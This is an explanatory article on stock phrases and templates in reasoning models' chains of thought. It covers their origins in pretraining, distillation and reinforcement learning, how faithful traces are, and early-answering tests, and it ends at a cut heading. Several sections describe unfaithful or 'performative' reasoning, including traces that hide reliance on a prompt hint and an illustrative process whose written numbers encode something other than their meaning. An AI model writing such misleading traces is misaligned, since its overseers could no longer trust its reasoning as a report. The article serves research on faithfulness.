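# Stock Phrases and Reasoning Templates in Model Chains of Thought

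## What are stock phrases in model reasoning, and what would count as bypassed computation?

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long traces. On hard math problems, their traces run to thousands of words and repeat the same phrases, such as "Okay, so I need to find", "Let me double-check" and "Wait".

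A person who mutters "wait" while doing a sum has usually noticed something, and readers tend to interpret these words the same way when a model writes them. Whether that interpretation is right is an empirical question. Doubts about it need careful wording, because people easily confuse the claim that the model already had the answer with the separate claim that the words had no effect.

### How a model writes a trace

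A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end. The user's prompt is $S_0$. The loop is the same for the trace and for the final answer.

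In each run, the text passes through a fixed stack of layers, and every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations can hold results that never appear in the text. Researchers can record and overwrite the activations in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Levy and colleagues compare the process to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Anyone in that position would leave intermediate results on the board, but might also do three sums mentally and write down only the last, or use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. (Real systems do keep old activations in a cache, for speed. The cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.)

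A single pass through a model's layers can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but it struggles with a procedure whose number of steps depends on the input, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Writing intermediate text lets the model get around this limit. In an idealised setting that the paper cites, a model that may write $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$ can simulate any computation of $t(n)$ steps.

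Two kinds of training turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on finished traces so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, the score often depends only on the final answer and the format.

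DeepSeek combined the two. It first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, but found that its traces were hard to read and tended to mix languages. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers fine-tuned the model on thousands of example traces in a conversational style, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on selected outputs and finished with more reinforcement learning. Either kind of training can make a phrase common even if the phrase does nothing useful.

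### Stock phrases and templates

A stock phrase is a short phrase that recurs across many traces, regardless of the problem. A reasoning template is a recurring sequence of steps, such as restate, solve, double-check, conclude. Researchers have categorized the sentences in traces in several ways, and some of their categories consist largely of stock phrases.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did it without fixing the categories beforehand. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence, let an algorithm find a handful of groups, and had a language model name them. In one small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces, three groups stand out:

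- "Problem Restatement" holds goal statements, such as "Okay, so I need to figure out".
- "Metacognitive Self-Prompts" holds cues like "Let me think" and "Let me double-check". The definition covers the cue only and leaves out the recalling or calculating that follows.
- "Reevaluation Signals" holds interruptions that begin "Wait, but" or "hold on".

Other groups, such as "Numeric Computation", contain many numbers from the problem. Activations also encode which words a sentence contains, so the groups may partly reflect phrasing. They therefore don't establish that the model treats self-prompts as a distinct kind of operation.

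A second scheme comes from mathematics education. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld divided recordings of students thinking aloud into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these labels to R1's solutions of SAT problems and also uses the label "Monitor" for short interjections with no substantive content. In its guidebook for annotators, the label for a sentence starting with "Wait" depends on what follows. "Wait." alone is Monitor, "Wait, let me make sure" is Verify because it announces a check, and "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" is Analyze because it includes a bit of arithmetic.

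A later, larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), added an eighth label for giving the answer and labelled 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote on 100 olympiad-level problems. In the reasoning models' traces, reading, analysis and planning dominate the start, calculation peaks in the middle, and verification rises towards the end. This rough shared order is a template in the loose sense, but it gives little reason to doubt the reasoning, since any sensible solver reads the problem before calculating.

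In the seven reasoning models with open traces, Monitor sentences made up only about 1 to 2 percent of the tokens, while Verify sentences made up 9 to 12 percent. Bare interjections are therefore a small part of the text. If formulaic text replaces computation to any significant extent, it must do so mostly in longer passages of restating and re-checking.

### An invented example

Suppose a reasoning model is asked how many pencils a school has left after buying 17 boxes of 12 and handing out 58. It might write the following (the trace is made up).

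| Line | Text | Formulaic or specific to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okay, so I need to find how many pencils are left. | Formulaic opening, specific ending |
| 2 | Let me work through this step by step. | Formulaic |
| 3 | 17 × 12 = 194. | Specific, and wrong |
| 4 | 194 − 58 = 136. | Specific |
| 5 | Wait, let me double-check that. | Formulaic |
| 6 | 17 × 10 = 170 and 17 × 2 = 34, so 17 × 12 = 204. | Specific |
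| 7 | 204 − 58 = 146. | Specific |
| 8 | Hmm, let me make sure. | Formulaic |
| 9 | 146 + 58 = 204. That seems right. | Specific sum, formulaic verdict |
| 10 | So the answer is 146. | Formulaic frame, specific number |

Lines 2, 5 and 8 would fit just as well into a trace about train timetables. Line 9 contains the problem's numbers and looks like verification, but it tests only the subtraction. The same check would have passed the wrong answer, since 136 + 58 = 194.

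### What a phrase can do

Line 5 could play any of three roles.

"Wait" could be a report of an internal state. Suppose the activations just before line 5 differ depending on whether line 3 contains a mistake, and this difference makes "Wait" more likely. Then the word carries information about the model's internal state, even if nothing later depends on it.

A stock phrase could trigger the computation that follows it. Once the model has written "Wait, let me double-check that", every later forward pass takes those words as input, and a recalculation is presumably more likely to follow than it would be after "So the answer is". This doesn't require any internal sign of a mistake, so a model that wrote "Wait" at random intervals would still occasionally catch an error.

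Or it could be filler, which neither reflects a relevant state nor changes what comes next.

A phrase can be both a report and a trigger. Levy and colleagues give two reasons why triggers are also harder to distinguish from filler than they seem. Each extra token slightly increases the available computation, whatever the token is, so a phrase might help just by adding tokens. A phrase might also steer later text in a way unrelated to its English meaning, so "I need to reconsider this approach" could be a code for something else. They illustrate this with a process that computes a number sequence correctly but adds ten to every value it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. This is only a possibility for everyday stock phrases, but it is a reason to treat whether a phrase had an effect and whether it meant what it seemed to mean as separate questions.

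### Two questions about bypass

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, speak of "bypass regimes", in which a model writes a plausible trace while its answer shows little causal reliance on it. For a particular phrase at a particular point, this idea breaks into two questions:

1. Was the answer already settled when the model wrote the phrase?
2. Did the phrase affect anything afterwards?

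A trace's final answer is settled at a given point if the model would already give that answer there, and keep to it, without writing the rest of the trace. If the model would answer 136 just before line 5 but finishes with 146, then 146 was not yet settled at that point.

The natural test is early answering: cut the trace at that point and make the model answer at once. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns the test into a number. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the final answer when the model has only the first $k$ of $T$ tokens of its trace, and $p_T$ the probability when it has them all. The score is the average gap between the two,

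$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are (here each is a simple yes-or-no distribution). A score of zero means that no part of the trace moved the probability at all: the answer depended on the question alone. Intermediate scores are harder to read. If the probability makes a single jump, the score grows both with the size of the jump and with how late it comes, so a small late change and a large early one can look alike.

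For the second question, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage. They restart the model many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the original answer:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the success rate when continuing from the text $s$ before the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the success rate after step $a$ is added. If nearly every restart from before line 6 would redo the multiplication in some form, line 6 scores about zero even though the multiplication helps produce the answer. The measure also depends only on the answer, so it misses cases where a phrase changes the rest of the trace without changing the answer.

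The pencil trace can illustrate every combination of answers to the two questions.

If the model would answer 136 when stopped at line 5, its final answer is still open at that point. Deleting line 5 would show whether the phrase matters. If the model then goes straight to "So the answer is 136", the phrase rescued the solution. If line 6 appears anyway, line 6 does the computation and the phrase only signals that it is coming.

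By line 8, the model would already answer 146 if stopped. If it would have gone on to the sum in line 9 even without line 8's "Hmm, let me make sure", the phrase had no effect. This is the clearest case of performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the answer is already settled. But if the model would have skipped to line 10 without the phrase, then the phrase caused the check in line 9, even though the answer was already settled. Here the check only adds a few tokens, but in a worse run it might contain a mistake and lead the model away from the right answer.

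The words in the table are identical under all four explanations. A line also may not fit the case it is paired with. For example, the model could have settled on 146 before line 5 if its activations already held the correct product while the text had 194.

It also matters how early the answer settles. An answer settled at line 8 may depend entirely on lines 3 to 7, in which case the model has bypassed only its last check. The trace contributes nothing to an answer settled before line 1, but the model may still have computed that answer in its activations. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give this caveat about their own measure, which overwrites the activations at the trace's tokens, one layer at a time, and records how far the answer's probability falls. They add that a score near zero at one layer can also mean that the model had already copied what it needed from the trace at an earlier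 layer.

### Why a fixed script can still compute

None of this makes a template suspicious in itself. Suppose a pupil works out 1,752 ÷ 6 by long division. Six goes into 17 twice, leaving 5. Bringing down the next digit makes 55, and six goes into 55 nine times, leaving 1. Bringing down the last digit makes 12, and six goes into 12 twice, so the answer is 292. The pupil follows the same script as for every other long division, without deliberating. But each digit after the first depends on the previous remainder, and a pupil who can't do the whole division mentally needs these steps to reach 292.

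The number of rounds in long division also grows with the number of digits, so its length depends on the input, as Nwadike and colleagues require of reasoning. They further require that the choice of each step depend on intermediate results. Long division is clearly computation, but whether it meets that condition is arguable.

A template is a problem when it is cached, meaning that the model reproduces it from training without fitting it to the question. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model trained on ten thousand school word problems may handle the next one by something like muscle memory. One check is to change the 17 boxes to 19 and see whether lines 3, 6 and 7 change too. Even if they do, the model could have got its answer directly from the prompt without using those lines.

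### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the trace is to a reader. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define faithfulness more precisely in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. For a prompt $P$, chain of thought $C$ and answer $A$, a faithful trace meets three conditions.

- **Sufficiency:** $H(A \mid C)$ is low. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, so someone who has read the trace should be in little doubt about the answer. Lines 6 and 7 see to that here.
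- **Completeness:** $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. Given the trace, the prompt holds almost no further information about the answer. Had the prompt included the remark "the teacher thinks it is 146", and had the model followed the hint without mentioning it, the trace would fail.
- **Necessity:** $A$ depends causally on $C$. Change 204 to 214 in lines 6 and 7, let the model continue from there, and it should end on 156. If it still ends on 146, it was not relying on those lines.

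The conditions are independent, and Jia and colleagues require all of them. They point out that necessity can't be established by reading the transcript alone, because that takes an intervention. Even when the text is necessary, it may not mean what it appears to mean. The process that writes every number ten too high depends entirely on what it has written, yet its text would mislead anyone who read it.

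The presence or absence of formulaic wording therefore cannot settle the matter. The "Wait" in line 5 might be an accurate report and the turning point of the solution, even if many other traces contain the same word. A fresh, detailed sentence might also rationalise an answer that the model had before it began the trace.

Du and colleagues measured how two checks in a reasoning model's solution to a competition geometry problem affected its chance of reaching its final answer. In one step, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and the chance did not change. In a later step, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to about 94 percent because this check uncovered a wrong sign. Du and colleagues consider the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. This is slightly overstated,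 since the second step names a particular point and a reader could have guessed correctly that the more specific check mattered. But that would have been a guess based on wording, and confirming it took repeated restarts of the model.

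## Where do the phrases come from, and why do different models share them?

A phrase like "Wait" could enter a language model at any stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has had little or no training in answering questions. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected material such as mathematics and worked solutions. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow.

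The best-known account traces the phrases to reinforcement learning, but most of the later evidence suggests that both the phrases and the skill of re-examining work appear before that stage, and not always together. The account comes from DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. During that training, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" at which the model seemed to have learned to re-examine its work. If the model had begun writing "wait" because it had learned this skill, readers would have some reason to trust the word as a sign that the model was re-examining its work.

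### Reflective wording before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. They looked for reflection in the answers both by searching for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and by asking another model to detect it. They combined the results because each method made mistakes. Nearly all the base models showed at least some reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, that model wrote the stage direction "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking". This wording looks like something picked up from informal writing on the web.

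Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' answers, while Llama models tended to use "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the pretraining data explain this. Their phrase list leaves out "wait" because it produced too many false hits, so the counts are evidence about reflective wording in general but not about that word.

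Adding "Wait" can help a model correct a mistake even before pretraining has finished. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly trained models on grade-school problems, each with a chain of thought that contained a deliberate mistake. The further pretraining had gone, the more often the models recovered from the mistake, even without a cue. Adding "Wait," made them recover more often still. This gain appeared only in answers where the model then reflected explicitly, which did about as well as answers cued with "Wait, I made a mistake". The paper concludes that explicit reflection causes the gain. The experiment does show that the cue has a causal effect, since the researchers inserted it themselves, but the evidence about reflection is weaker, because a model may reflect mainly on problems where it can already spot the mistake.

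Self-correction can also appear without the phrase. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1-style training in which the model developed elaborate self-correction but never adopted R1-Zero's "Wait, wait" phrasing.

### The history of one word

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often 120 models and training checkpoints used "wait" per 1,000 tokens in their solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Six of their cases are below. "Zero-RL" means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, as with R1-Zero.

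| Model and training | Accuracy, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL on the finished base | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
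| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning after researchers planted the word | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The first row is typical. Across 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lacked the word "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. "Hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. General-Reasoner is the exception, and Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in its base, whose pretraining included an increased share of reasoning data. Some of the accuracy gain is easy to get, since the base in the first row, for example, scores badly partly because of the prompt format.

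So models mostly learn "wait" from training text. Developers had fine-tuned 14 of the models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of the 14 began using it. The exception, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, hardly uses it and opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. OLMo-3 is the clearest case because its developers released the model from every stage of training. The word was nearly absent after pretraining and common after mid-training, when the data included thinking traces.

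Later changes depend on the training recipe. OLMo-3's zero-RL more than doubled the rate. "Wait," also often lost its comma, runs like "Wait, wait" became more common, and the sentences it opened shrank from about twelve words to six. But when Kou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning from the same base for 400 steps, the rate fell slightly. This fits a wider pattern in which phrase habits vary more with the training recipe than with model size.

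The last row comes from an experiment in which a small Qwen model was fine-tuned to use the word, on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". Reinforcement learning then removed it from more than three million tokens of output while accuracy nearly doubled, so that model plainly did not need the word. But the "Wait" had served no purpose in those ordinary sentences, so the result doesn't imply that training would also remove one that triggers a useful check.

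The models in this study differ in many ways besides their use of "wait", and all of the reinforcement learning was on mathematics in English, with models of at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, the agreement among the zero-RL runs is hard to dismiss. R1-Zero is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its base model already wrote "wait" sometimes.

### How reinforcement learning makes a pattern common

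A popular algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek used, shows how a phrase can spread. It compares a model's attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ has the reward $R_i$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the algorithm computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

and applies this score to every token in attempt $i$. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token in a right attempt gets a score of about 1.73 and each token in a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A "Wait" in a right attempt gets exactly the same push as the multiplication that made it right.

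If a phrase makes no difference to success, the pushes toward and away from it roughly cancel over many attempts. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't consistently encourage or discourage the phrase, so other details of the training method can affect whether it becomes more common. For example, Liu and colleagues pointed out that GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens thus gets half the penalty per token of a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens, which favours long wrong answers. This division may explain part of why traces grow longer during this kind of training, which many people have read as a sign of developing reflection.

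Patterns that do make a difference behave differently. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built a task that let them control what the model knew before reinforcement learning. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, and replace the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't just rely on school arithmetic. An evaluation problem might start with 5, add 3, multiply by 4 and ask for the result (32, which wraps to 10). An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number.

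A model can solve either kind of problem forward, by applying the operations in order, or backward, by undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning is natural for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion; the opposite pairing works but requires the model to build and solve an equation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on solutions that were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture, using problems of two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

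| Solutions used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on 6–9 steps after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The models that could use only one method stayed poor at the problems it didn't suit. The model that could use both applied them at random at first, but within about 40 training steps it was applying the right method to each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. They also saw improvement within a method, though it was slower and happened only when the new problems were harder than the old ones. They saw no new method emerge.

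They then changed the proportions of the two problem types. When 90 percent of the training problems were evaluations, forward reasoning rose to about 90 percent of the model's solutions. From the outputs alone, one style would have seemed to take over, but the model had only learned which style suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking and "aha moments" may have multiplied in the same way. If backtracking passages in the pretraining data often begin with "Wait", then training that favors backtracking would also make the word more common. The experiment shows that a pattern that becomes more common may still serve a purpose, but it did not directly address single words, and it used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an artificial task. Other researchers report that much longer reinforcement learning can produce new abilities.

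Venhoff and colleagues, whose sentence categories appeared earlier, tested a related idea on existing models. Their claim is that base models already know how to carry out steps such as checking or setting a subgoal, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use them. To test it, they tried to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from its base model:

1. For each sentence category, they found a direction in the base model's activations that pushes it towards that kind of step.
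2. They let the base model write the solution, with the reasoning model running alongside.
3. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they read off which category was active in the reasoning model and pushed the base model in the matching direction.

The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model this hybrid closes. For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5 percent of a set of grade-school problems. The reasoning model that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning solved 97.2 percent, and the hybrid solved 95.5 percent, closing about 94 percent of the gap. Over four such pairs and three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid closed about 76 percent of the gap on average, although the researchers steered only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. When they chose the category at random in two of the pairs, the hybrid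 closed only 20 to 28 percent.

The paper reports a recovery of only 11 percent for models fine-tuned on R1's traces. (The four purely fine-tuned models average nearer 8.5 percent. The higher figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on traces teaches a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use the ones it already has. They acknowledge that their method may instead have been worse at finding the right directions for the fine-tuned models. In the hybrid, a finished reasoning model also decides at every point of disagreement what kind of step should come next, so the claim that the base model can already reason this way holds only when it has that guidance.

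### Copying a teacher's traces

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In reasoning distillation, the teacher solves a large set of problems, and developers fine-tune the student on the solutions, including the whole chains of thought. This training weights every token equally, so the student is trained as much on "Hmm, let me make sure" as on the step that solves the problem. Distillation is also the simplest reason why different models share phrases. OLMo-3's "Think" version, for instance, learned from about 2.3 million traces by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

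A student that meets a new problem might continue in its teacher's manner or fall back on its own. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to tell, sentence by sentence. They let a distilled student solve problems that were not in its training data, then fed each solution back through three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, each model's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to those tokens,

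$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

which keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they are long. Comparing the three scores sorts the sentence into one of four groups:

- **Shared:** all three models give it nearly the same score.
- **Teacher:** the teacher's score is well above the original student's.
- **Student:** the original student's score is well above the teacher's.
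- **Boosted:** teacher and original student roughly agree, but the distilled student's score differs from theirs and is usually higher.

For example, if "Wait, let me double-check that" scored 0.60 with the teacher, 0.05 with the original student and 0.70 with the distilled student, it would count as a teacher sentence. If its score with the original student were 0.55 instead, it would count as boosted, meaning that the student could already have written it and distillation made it more likely to do so.

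They tested this on two students distilled by DeepSeek and on LIMO-v2, a model with several teachers, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the text. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the distilled students analyse the question and plan, but boosted sentences soon became more common. A good part of a distilled model's style therefore comes from what it could already write.

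In LIMO-v2's correct answers, boosted sentences were common in the later stages, but in the two smaller DeepSeek students, they were more common in wrong answers. Liu, Yan and colleagues infer that distillation can also activate unhelpful patterns. However, wrong answers may come from harder problems that call for different sentences, and the label "teacher sentence" describes likelihood without proving where a sentence came from. The method also cannot show whether the student uses a copied sentence for the same purpose as the teacher.

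Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, came closer to that question by looking at length. The first Chinese phrase refers to someone who copies the elegant walk of another city's people and forgets his own; the second refers to a pupil who surpasses the master. If a model's effort tracks difficulty, it should write more on problems that take people longer, so they correlated the logarithm of each model's token count with human response times on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for six students distilled from it, and 0.53 for related models without reasoning distillation. Although the students' token counts tracked human response times less closely than those of the related models, their average accuracy was higher, at 90.0 percent against 85.7.

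Hu and colleagues explain this with a "linear inflation law". The students' average token count divided by accuracy was about 2.44 times that of the comparison models, and they describe the students as stretching every answer by a fixed factor regardless of difficulty. But multiplying every token count by 2.44 would raise each logarithm by the same amount and leave the correlation with human times unchanged. The correlation fell, so the students must also have distributed their words differently across problems. The factor describes averages over six pairs of models, and the lower correlation is better evidence that the students copied the teacher's length but not how the teacher varies it between problems.

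That evidence is also limited because Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models for comparison instead of raw base models, so most of the comparison models are siblings of DeepSeek's distilled models, not the models DeepSeek started from. Still, length is one part of a teacher's style that a student can apparently copy without copying what controlled it.

### Does training make models more alike?

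Having the same teachers would explain why models share phrases, but people often make the broader claim that training narrows what models produce. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used OLMo-3's released checkpoints to find out when in post-training this happens. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

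The "Think" version learned from the two teachers' traces. "Instruct" answers directly and learned from a broader mix of data. Both then went through preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. "RL-Zero" went through only reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Change in fine-tuning | Change in preference tuning | Change in reinforcement learning | Remaining |
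|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Imitation therefore accounts for most of Think's loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow pair of teachers, which is plausible, but they did not vary the teachers directly. Instruct is hard to compare with Think because its fine-tuning started from Think's already narrowed checkpoint and partly widened it again. On mathematics, a good part of the loss is harmless because a model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer different wrong answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 57 to 64 percent of the narrowing remained.

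Their other measures gave mixed results. Variety of wording, measured by counting distinct word sequences, held steady or rose. On creative-writing prompts, Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The answers used more varied words for more similar content, which is nearly the opposite of what stock phrases would suggest. A third measure uses a classifier that judges whether one answer contradicts or follows from another. On this measure, diversity fell on most tasks, but the trained models still made logically different claims. Think's answers to contested questions of value continued to contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether this reflected a range of viewpoints or mere inconsistency.

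They removed the chains of thought before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. Suppressing the trace lowered accuracy on hard tasks but restored almost no diversity, so writing a trace does not cause the narrowing. The narrowing also differs from template collapse, in which traces stop varying between problems.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar responses to the same open-ended prompts. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 prompts from each of 25 models, and measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models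 mostly offered a river.

Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of responses as a reference, and these scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But those pairs answered different prompts, and any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using pairs of responses that answer the same prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of about 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8.

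Some of the effect survives, since the original paper's same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. The models also do often compare time to a river. A river appeared in about 80 percent of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models, and in 90 percent of the original responses they could examine. They object to the description of two clusters, a river and a weaver, because the weaver was rare and many other images made up the rest. Jiang and colleagues are more careful on both points in their current text. They call the clusters visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional plot and warn that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

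There is still no reliable comparison with people. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and nobody yet knows how often human writers would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The evidence supports some convergence in what models produce, but its size is uncertain. Both papers also studied answers to open-ended prompts, not reasoning traces, so neither is evidence that models reason alike.

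### Similar texts, different steps

The closest evidence for traces comes from *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (October 2026), in which Sun, Mei and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same problems in seven languages and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They kept pairs of responses in which both answers were correct and compared the traces in three ways. Overall similarity is the cosine between embeddings of the whole responses. Step similarity is the average similarity between each step and its closest counterpart in the other trace. Order agreement measures whether matching steps come in the same sequence, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

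Across models and benchmarks, overall similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, step similarity from 0.50 to 0.63, and order agreement from 0.31 to 0.47. These measures use different scales, so the raw gaps between them mean little, and it is safer to compare how each one ranks the pairs. Of the pairs in the top quarter for overall similarity, between 52 and 67 percent were outside the top quarter for step similarity. The figure would be 75 percent if the two measures were unrelated, so overall similarity is a poor guide to whether two traces contain the same steps.

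To check whether translation explained all of these results, Sun and colleagues compared two of the models' traces for English questions with their traces for English paraphrases of the same questions. For 272 of 337 questions, the steps were more similar between paraphrases than between languages. But the two measures still disagreed, with 41 to 60 percent of the pairs with the highest overall similarity falling outside the top quarter for step similarity. In a small test, bilingual readers judged whether two traces gave equivalent reasoning, using 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs. Their judgements correlated with step similarity at 0.37 and 0.44 respectively, and hardly at all with overall similarity. The readers saw traces from only one model, and different written steps don't necessarily mean different computation inside the model. Still, a high overall score can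 hide real differences between the steps, which are the evidence a reader has.

Shared wording is thus good evidence that two models learned from the same text or the same teacher, but much weaker evidence that they reason alike. Suppose two models solve the pencil problem and both write "Wait, let me double-check that". One then multiplies 17 by 12 again, while the other only adds the 58 pencils back to its result. Both may have learned the sentence from R1, but only the first would catch a mistake in the multiplication. A third model might redo the multiplication but introduce it with "But", so its wording would look less like the first model's than the second's does. To find out whether two models reason alike, a reader has to compare what they do after the phrase and then check whether their answers depended on those steps.

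## Does cutting the reasoning short change the answer?

To find out when an answer settled, researchers apply early answering along the whole trace:

1. Let the model write a full trace and a final answer.
2. Cut the trace after some sentence, or before the first one, so that nothing is left.
3. Give the model the question and the shortened trace, followed by text that makes it answer at once, such as "The answer is (".
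4. Repeat this for every cutting point and compare each forced answer with the final one.

The comparison is with the model's own final answer, even if that answer is wrong. A trace therefore counts as changing the answer whether it corrects a mistake or leads the model away from a correct answer.

Experiments that cut the reasoning short have found that the model's answer often settles well before the trace ends, especially when the model only has to pick from a few options. The answer settles later when the model has to calculate. But a model can still write something useful after its answer has settled, so these results don't show that the rest of the trace is unnecessary.

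### The original experiment

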